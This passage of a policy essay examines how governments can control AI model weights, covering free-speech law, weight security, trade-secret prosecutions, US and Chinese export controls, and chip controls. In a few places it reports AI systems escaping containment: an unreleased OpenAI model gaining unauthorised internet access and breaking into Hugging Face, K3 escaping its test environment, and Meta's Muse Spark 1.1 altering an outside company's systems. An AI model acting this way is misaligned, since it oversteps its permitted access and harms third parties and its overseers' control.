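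Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. He agrees that the government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that object code isn't speech, and that people may likewise have a right to use a model. But he responds that most people use hosted models and never need the weights. That response is weaker for people who chose an open-weight model because they didn't want a provider to see their questions.

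Rozenshtein also grants that publishing weights can be a protest, as wearing the RSA T-shirt was. The First Amendment would then cover the protest, but a rule that passed intermediate scrutiny could still stop it.

Someone who reposts leaked weights might cite *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected people who passed on a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded. The gun-file plaintiffs cited it too, but the Third Circuit rejected the comparison because the call, between union officials discussing a pay dispute, was itself classic protected speech. The same reasoning would probably defeat a claim about leaked weights, unless a court had already accepted that weights are speech.

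### What each outcome would allow

No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech. A recent AI case involves compelled speech instead. The AI company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a judge declined to block the law, though according to Lawfare he saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for xAI. The case is on appeal.

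If courts decide that the First Amendment doesn't cover weights, the government will need little more than a sensible reason and statutory authority to regulate them. The statutory authority may be the harder requirement to meet. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Research papers would remain protected speech even if weights were not.

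If courts decide that weights are speech but that a rule targets what the weights do, they would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule would materially reduce it, so evidence about rebuilding costs and lags would matter. A licence requirement for a model that can attack software in ways no public model can would have a decent chance of being upheld. The same requirement for a model no better than Kimi K3 would be hard to justify, because anyone can already download K3. Courts would weigh the claim that control is futile rule by rule, and the government could answer it with evidence.

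A rule aimed at what a model expresses would face strict scrutiny, a test the government rarely passes. One example is a law that denied licences to models with disfavoured political views. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that an administration could use its current, loosely defined powers to punish a company whose model it considers "too woke".

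Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. He proposed in October that any licensing regime for them include First Amendment protections anyway, without waiting for an answer. Earlier licensing cases, going back to a 1965 dispute over film censorship, suggest that courts expect clear standards for refusal, short deadlines, quick access to a judge, and a government that has to justify each refusal. A scheme without these protections can be ruled unconstitutional, as happened in Bernstein's case.

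The protections would make the government somewhat slower and less secretive, especially when the reason for a refusal is classified. But they would make a licensing system much more likely to survive if courts later decided that weights are speech. They would also require changes to current practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models under a framework that the Trump administration had not released by mid-October. Developers can't easily challenge a refusal when they haven't seen the criteria.

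Whether the law protects weights as speech matters less for closed-weight models. A company that keeps its weights secret isn't trying to publish them, so a law requiring it to guard them against theft would not restrict its speech.

The First Amendment also restrains only American governments, so it would give a Chinese company no defence against the export licences that China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed. It might, however, protect Americans who want to download what foreign developers publish. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. An American who wanted a copy of K3 could cite that case against a ban on downloading it, but would first have to persuade a court to treat a file of 2.8 trillion numbers like material that people read.

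## Controls while the developer still holds the weights

A government has more ways to control a closed-weight model than officials had to control ciphers. The weights are stored in a small number of data centres and belong to a company with offices, bank accounts and employees who can be imprisoned. The government can place controls on the stored file, the service through which customers use the model, or the company's decision to publish the weights.

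### Guarding the file

Model weights are harder to protect than an encryption key. An AES key is at most 256 bits long, so it fits inside a tamper-resistant chip, like the one in a bank card, that encrypts messages without revealing the key. Weights take up terabytes, and every group of servers that answers customers needs a working copy in memory. A popular model may therefore exist in hundreds of copies at once, and the engineers who keep those servers running need some access to them.

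The size of the file also helps the defender. A 2-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to copy out over a gigabit connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes eighteen and a half days, which leaves more time to notice it. On a small installation, customers would hardly notice the limit, because the answers are text and 10 megabits a second is enough for about 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each, every second.

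RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known scale for the security of model weights in 2024. Each of its five levels describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
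| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so a successful $10 million theft costs far less than repeating the run. Only an attack on the scale of level 5 costs more than the computation it saves. Two years later, repeating the run may cost between $2 million and $8 million, so a thief with $10 million could train a model for less than the cost of the theft. A developer therefore needs its best security when a model is new, and can reasonably relax it as the model ages.

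Developers disclose little about where they stand on this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had strengthened the protections around the weights of Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data. The protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments, and Anthropic did not claim they would stop the most capable insiders. By the company's own account, that is roughly level 3 without the protection against insiders.

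The evidence from 2026 is indirect and not very reassuring. In July an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards and which had obtained internet access without authorisation. Failing to contain a program is different from failing to stop a thief, but a developer relies on the same network boundary to prevent both.

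### What trade-secret law adds

Trade-secret law deals with theft after it happens. American law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It forbids taking the secret by improper means but lets people work out the same thing for themselves, so a rival may train an equivalent model from public knowledge. Someone who posts stolen weights on BitTorrent is still liable, but the weights are no longer secret.

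The closest thing to a test is the case of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. At his trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages, which included no model weights but described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

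In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. In one document, the company claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's identity card to make Ding appear to be at the office while he was in China.

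Ding took the kind of unpublished engineering knowledge that a well-funded outsider lacks. A limit on outgoing data would not have done much to stop him, because 2,000 pages fit easily on a memory stick.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that Judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out part of the conviction because he found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, had known or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to twelve months less a day, saying the usual range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious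 the theft was. The statute allows up to ten years for each count.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reported that the measures may freeze American assets and restrict banking, and that MiraclePlus denied having invested. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions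 on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The law could reach Ding because he lived in California, but it reached the companies in China only through their dealings with American banks and investors. More than four years passed between the first upload and the sentence, which is longer than a model's weights stay near the frontier. Trade-secret law probably deters some employees who have careers to lose in the United States, but it does much less to deter a foreign intelligence service.

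### The order to Anthropic

A developer that sells hosted access keeps the weights but lets strangers use the model, so a government can also control the service. The US government tried this in June 2026.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released only days earlier. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, the bureau cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

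Commerce issued the order as an unpublished letter, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. According to the National Law Review, the letter required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before making the models available to any foreign person anywhere. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned with additional safeguards on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, while Mythos stayed restricted to approved American institutions.

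This was effective enforcement. In the 1990s the US government spent years licensing encryption exports, investigating Phil Zimmermann and defending its rules in court, but strong encryption programs spread anyway. In 2026 the government sent a letter to one company, and almost everyone lost access to two of the world's most capable models overnight. The government could also insist on changes when the models came back. Anthropic put its new safeguards into the only copies of Fable that customers could use, whereas Moonshot could not add safeguards to a copy of Kimi K3 that someone has already downloaded.

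But the order was very crude. Commerce wanted to keep the models from hostile foreigners, and the only quick way to do so was to cut off American users too, including hospitals, banks and programmers. A more precise control would need reliable identity checks on every customer, including the people behind each company's account. Anthropic already barred customers in China from using Claude, yet it says Chinese companies got in through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The "trusted partners" exemption avoids the problem by admitting only vetted organisations, which works for a few dozen institutions but not for a mass-market product.

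### Whether an answer is an export

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American rules define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A customer in Paris who asks Fable a question receives a few paragraphs of text, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009 Commerce advised that selling computing capacity over a network is not in itself an export, because the customer receives no controlled software or technology. An answer might contain controlled technology, such as a design for a missile part, but most answers don't.

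The June letter reportedly relied on the rules about military intelligence, which may explain how Commerce got around this. Those rules restrict some services that Americans provide to foreign military intelligence agencies, even when no item crosses a border. They are a strange basis for barring every foreigner, since most foreigners don't work for such agencies. Commerce could reply that Anthropic had no way to tell which ones did.

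No court appears to have tested either argument. Anthropic complied, and the restrictions on Fable ended before a case could have got far. The company had been willing to fight the government earlier in the year, after the president directed federal agencies in February to stop using its technology. A district court blocked parts of that action on 26 March. An unpublished letter is harder for outsiders to challenge because they can't read its requirements.

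The National Law Review warns companies that Washington can switch off a model instantly but that "flipping it back on requires a lawsuit", though its own examples suggest that restrictions can be lifted more easily. The Commerce Department stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and let them resume that July without any public document, and Fable was back in under three weeks. Closer government involvement does seem to have lasted. OpenAI reportedly accepted US government approval rights over some of its customers.

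### What the shutdown cost

At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France told President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies too. Graylin and Rosenwasser make the same argument. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

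Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response, but Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. They also point out that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have happened before 12 June. Customers had been moving to cheaper Chinese models for a year and a half, and the order gave them another reason to switch.

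They also argue that the order locked most American laboratories' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This is probably an overstatement. Many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, and the export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. If the letter followed the usual definition of a foreign person, it affected people on work visas but not everyone born abroad. Nationality is also a poor guide to who poses a risk. Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, so a licence rule of this kind would have let him go on working.

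Shutting off a model damages trust, though the damage is hard to measure. A foreign company that builds its customer service on Fable now knows that an American official can turn the model off without notice. The company can avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on its own servers, with some loss of quality. Each shutoff makes the next one a little less effective, because fewer of its targets still depend on the service.

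### The American rule on weights

When the government wrote to Anthropic, it already had a published rule for weights but had stopped enforcing it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule on the spread of AI. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

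A developer that wanted to send weights abroad could work out what the rule required by answering these questions:

1. Did training take at least 10^26 operations? If not, the rule did not apply.
2. Had the developer published the weights? If so, it needed no licence.
3. Was the model weaker than the best open-weight model? If so, it again needed no licence.
4. Where were the weights going? Everything left needed a licence, and Commerce would normally refuse one unless the destination was on a short list of allies.

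The third question made the threshold rise as open models improved. Without it, the United States would soon have been requiring licenses to export models that anyone could match by downloading an open one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in January 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026, which is less than the largest Chinese models have used.

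The rule also claimed authority over weights that foreigners had trained anywhere in the world, if they had used a data centre built around American AI chips. Nearly every serious developer uses such chips, but it is hard to see how Commerce would have found out that a foreign company had moved a file between two foreign countries.

Under the publication exclusion, a developer needed a licence to put its weights on a server in Dubai but could post the same file publicly without one. The exclusion makes sense if the controls are meant to protect secrets, since a published file is no longer secret. It makes less sense if they are meant to keep a dangerous ability away from hostile governments, because a developer can remove the control by making the weights available to everyone, including those governments.

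A government can also decline to exempt published weights from control. When Commerce took over encryption licensing at the end of 1996, it exempted other published software but kept control of encryption software, even if the author had put it on the internet. Bernstein and Junger challenged rules of this kind. A similar exception for weights would raise the same question about speech, and its chances in court would depend partly on whether comparable weights were already public.

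In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to a law firm's article in the National Law Review, it issued only a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. ECCN 4E091 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, and the law firm argued that Commerce could start enforcing it again without notice. Commerce promised in its regulatory plan to issue a replacement by the end of September 2026 that would formally remove the old text.

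### China's draft

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft with a similar threshold on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. For large models, it covers the weights and the unpublished work behind them.

The draft covers any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities. No released Chinese model appears to meet the compute threshold yet. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models with 2 trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The ranking test is vague because the draft does not specify whose ranking counts, and a model might also qualify through its number of users or its training efficiency.

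| | US rule of January 2025 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Weights | Weights, intermediate versions, source code, architecture and training techniques |
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking |
| Technology already public | Excluded | Excluded |
| Publishing for the first time | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Hosted access from abroad | Not covered | Not covered |
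| Putting a copy on servers abroad | Licence | Licence, automatic in lower-risk cases |
| Position in late 2026 | Not enforced since May 2025 | Draft, but registration is already compulsory |

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Chinese commerce ministry's explanation of how its draft export controls on AI treat services. A restricted technology is exported when it moves from inside China to outside it. A company therefore isn't exporting a restricted model when it lets foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website, but it is when it installs the model on servers abroad. If those servers belong to the company's own cloud, it can get an automatic licence.

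This is a more coherent line than the one the American government drew in June, because it distinguishes selling a model's answers from handing over a copy of the model. But it gives the ministry no way to stop people abroad from misusing a hosted model, which was what worried Commerce. Some of the draft's other entries address misuse more directly. They would prohibit exports of AI systems that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and require licences for some that search for software flaws.

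The draft also restricts the export of models based on their training data, using categories from existing Chinese data law. Companies could not export a model trained on "core data", and would need a licence for one trained on "important data". *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the licence requirement would not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company met several other conditions. An official would have trouble checking this from the weights, which don't include a list of the training data.

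The draft restricts publishing the least. Models that are already public are exempt, and a company that wants to publish a new one gets a licence automatically, almost as soon as it applies. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development. ChinaTalk noted that the draft gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule is final, and that a developer could stay under the 2-trillion-parameter threshold by building a slightly smaller model.

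Even an automatic licence gives the government advance notice of a release and the option to end automatic approval, neither of which it had when Moonshot released K3. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, which includes licensing weights to a foreign customer and selling control of the technology to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects the rule on selling control with Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. Weights can leave a country without theft or publication if a foreign buyer acquires the company that owns them.

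On 22 October, a social media account of China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing to foreign users, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The government evidently wanted to show that registration does not hinder either.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still treated the licensing rules as a proposal on 17 November. So did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, although the firm may have written it earlier. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that companies must register for now, even though the list of technologies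 and the activities that require registration remain unsettled.

### Whom withholding delays

Critics of all these controls object that withholding a model mainly delays people who obey the law. Commey's model, which gave the odds of defenders finishing their repairs in time, can also be used to estimate how much withholding delays each group.

Suppose that, while a developer withholds a model, members of each group find an adequate substitute at a constant average rate of λ a year. After t years, the share of the group still without one is e^(−λt). Publishing the model then would give new capability only to that share, because the rest already have something as good. The shares below use Commey's assumed rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, and a rate near zero for casual criminals.

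| Time since the developer began withholding | Sophisticated attackers without a substitute | Ordinary defenders without one | Casual criminals without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | nearly all |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | nearly all |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% | nearly all |

The objection is partly right on these numbers. Withholding hinders defenders more than the attackers it is supposed to stop, and Commey proves that this happens whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. But the gap is only eleven percentage points after a year, and withholding most hinders casual criminals, whom the objection leaves out.

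The lower rows of the table are also unrealistic, because Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. When a comparable open-weight model is released, attackers, defenders and casual criminals all get it on the same day. If that happens after six months, which is about the usual lag, withholding matters only during those six months. By the end of them, about 38% of the sophisticated attackers and 30% of the ordinary defenders would have found a substitute by themselves, so the attackers' advantage is fairly small. Where open models lag further behind, as K3 does in hacking, the advantage has longer to grow.

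Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much harm each group would do, which nobody has measured. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The policies were permanently controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, and permanently controlled access in 18.3%.

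These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Control won in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. The effect of each assumption is more useful than the totals. Control won in 25.3% of cases when sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9% when they were fastest. It won in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was lowest and in 38.2% when it was highest. So the answer depends more on how many ordinary criminals would use a model than on whether Beijing will get it anyway, which is the question that takes up most of the public debate.

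The incident at Hugging Face gives the objection some support. To reconstruct the attack, the company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models through APIs, but safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies. Hugging Face did not name the API providers, and one case doesn't show how often safeguards block legitimate investigations.

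Commey suggests that providers could offer identified emergency responders a special mode with logging and later review, or that critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines for emergencies. Both require someone to decide in advance who counts as a defender. After the June order, approved American institutions could still use Mythos, but a hospital in Lyon could not, even if it had the same vulnerable scanners as a hospital in Boston.

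## Controls that remain once weights are public

In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department ended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the department had sent Moonshot a similar letter in August, after the company published Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot could only have stopped selling its own hosted access, even if it complied. It could not have recalled the copies on other people's machines, seen what people were asking them, or forced anyone to install a safer version.

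A government can still regulate the companies and equipment that handle published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The right chokepoints depend on whom the government wants to stop.

### Who has to obey

| Where the rule applies | Who must comply | Who can avoid it | Harm it mainly reduces |
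|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that share models | American sites such as Hugging Face | Anyone who uses BitTorrent or a foreign site | Casual misuse |
| Cloud companies | American firms that sell a model's answers or rent out chips | Customers of foreign hosts, and owners of their own servers | Misuse by people without hardware |
| Commercial use | Companies with offices, customers or bank accounts in the United States | Criminals, hobbyists and foreign firms | Accidents in ordinary business |
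| Government purchasing | Federal agencies and their contractors | Everybody else | Spying or faults in official systems |
| Chips | Chip makers, exporters and data centres that use American chips | Smugglers and users of Chinese chips | Training of stronger models, and use on a large scale |

Hugging Face would take down a banned model, but Alibaba runs a similar site in China, and BitTorrent has no central operator. Some cloud companies run K3 themselves and sell access to it, so they know which model a customer is using and could drop it the same day. Others rent out servers and may know only that the chips are in use. Unless cloud companies had to inspect what their customers run, a ban would work much better on companies that sell access than on people who load the model themselves.

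Government purchasing rules are the easiest of these controls to defend in court, because the government can decline to buy a model without banning it. They may also have some effect outside government, since a contractor might not want to run one model for federal work and another for its other customers.

### The dispute of July and August 2026

US officials considered most of these measures after Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List the year before. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* also lists disclosure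 requirements, an emergency declaration that would restrict transactions, and summonses to hostile congressional committees.

Just Security also found it puzzling that officials would use export controls to restrict what Americans get from abroad. That seems fair, since the Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, but an American who downloads K3 is receiving a file.

The officials accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it had distilled Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions the same day, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security argues that companies with such complaints should go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing products. That probably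 wouldn't work for weights, because the appeals court that reviews the commission's decisions held in 2015, in a case about digital models of teeth, that the commission's power covers physical goods and not electronic transmissions.

Two industry letters followed, and reports often confuse them. On 22 July the Little Tech Association sent the administration a letter in which 179 startups said that denying them models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides over*. The letter that Nvidia promoted is dated 24 July and kept gathering signatures after that. Willison counted 235, and a later copy on Microsoft's website lists 273. Just Security merges the two letters when it writes that 179 companies signed and that Google, Amazon and OpenAI joined later.

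The later signatories of Nvidia's letter include Hugging Face, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the companies Washington would have relied on to enforce a ban. The letter concedes that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse" but says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign it, but OpenAI did, although both had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder, which cites the New York Times. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

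According to The Decoder, the administration then backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. It also set up a voluntary safety review for powerful models, which apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy thinks the industry campaign was partly responsible for the exclusion.

### Amodei's objection and MacCarthy's review

In a statement on Anthropic's website in late July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that he didn't consider one useful. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not it published the weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. His second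 fear is that criminals will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He accepts that open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this case, but argues that a ban that applied to American businesses would not help because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic would gain commercially from the first two, while the third would burden it and its competitors. Just Security suspects that Anthropic wants to use distillation accusations to remove its open-weight rivals. The statement doesn't call for that, but it doesn't define the "policy interventions" against distillers.

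Amodei dismisses a ban on the ground that attackers are not legitimate businesses, but this does not address one of the risks he lists for powerful models, "serious alignment problems", in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. An honest company can still deploy such a model. According to MacCarthy, researchers found that K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. A rule on commercial use would address accidents of this kind even if it did nothing about criminals.

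MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press in August, also opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models. He wants the government to review open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. His best example comes from Meta, an American company, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt a model from testing because its weights will be public.

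Critics reply that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This reply is weak because a provider that sells fine-tuning can monitor its customers and stop them, but it can't monitor people who run a downloaded model.

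A better reply would be to change the test so that testers strip out the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. Publication adds little danger if the model still gives little useful help with a weapon, but a model that gives a lot should fail even if the official version refuses. The UK and US institutes' work on K3 before its weights came out suggests that such reviews are feasible, but Moonshot did not have to wait for the results.

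It is also unclear who would do the testing. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. Just Security notes that China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to submit models for a political content check before offering them to the public, so Beijing would have difficulty objecting to the principle of testing before release.

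### A company, a lone attacker and a foreign state

Suppose K3's successor fails a review because it can break into hospital networks, and the United States bans it the day after its developer publishes the weights.

An insurance company in Ohio would obey a ban on using an open-weight model, because it has lawyers and auditors and can buy another model. The ban would reduce the chance that one of the company's automated agents damages somebody's systems, but the company would have to use a more expensive or less suitable model. It might also lose a tool for its own defence, like the open-weight model that Hugging Face turned to in July after closed models refused the work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a Hugging Face post that names those closed models as Claude Opus and Fable. A sensible ban would therefore need an exemption for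 security work.

A lone attacker can ignore the ban, and the objection that weights spread in minutes is strongest here. A file as large as K3's takes hours to download over most connections, but nobody could stop the download, and the attacker could rent the necessary servers abroad.

MacCarthy answers that a ban would drive the model underground, where it would become as unattractive as the rest of the dark web. That would deter careless and lazy criminals, who could no longer pay an American host a few dollars for the model's answers, but not someone with a few thousand dollars and a plan. Deterring casual misuse has some importance because, in Commey's comparison of policies, the case for control depended heavily on how much of it people expected.

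A foreign state would be unaffected, because its intelligence service could download the file on the first day and run it in its own data centres. To address this, MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China on narrow, technical risks. He thinks the United States would have more bargaining power if it made passing the review a condition of selling in the American market. Moonshot has something to lose there, since K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with it, but a military laboratory that publishes nothing has no such incentive.

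### Why chips stay within reach

Governments can still regulate the hardware a model runs on after its weights are public. Nvidia's chips are made in a few factories, and the largest clusters fill buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. A government can require a license to sell a chip, ask where it went, and send an inspector to look for it.

How much chip controls matter depends on what the owner of the weights wants to do. Running one copy of K3 takes about sixteen chips. Serving a large country's companies, or its army, takes many thousands. Training a successor with 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 chips for a hundred days. Chip controls therefore limit training the most and running a single copy the least, so they address Amodei's first fear much better than his second. He argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because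 its own chip production is limited.

The United States bans sales of the most advanced chips to China. In October 2023 it also began restricting exports to other countries of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the chips apparently could rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. In a letter that MeriTalk describes, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

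### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a company in that trade based in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the figure from a Bloomberg review of trade records. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and took some of their assets as security.

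American officials suspect that Megaspeed may have gone beyond renting and diverted chips to China itself, which the export rules plainly forbid. Megaspeed says it obeys the rules, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

The investigation was slow. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the government's own timeline:

- In 2024 Commerce opened the investigation.
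- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side.

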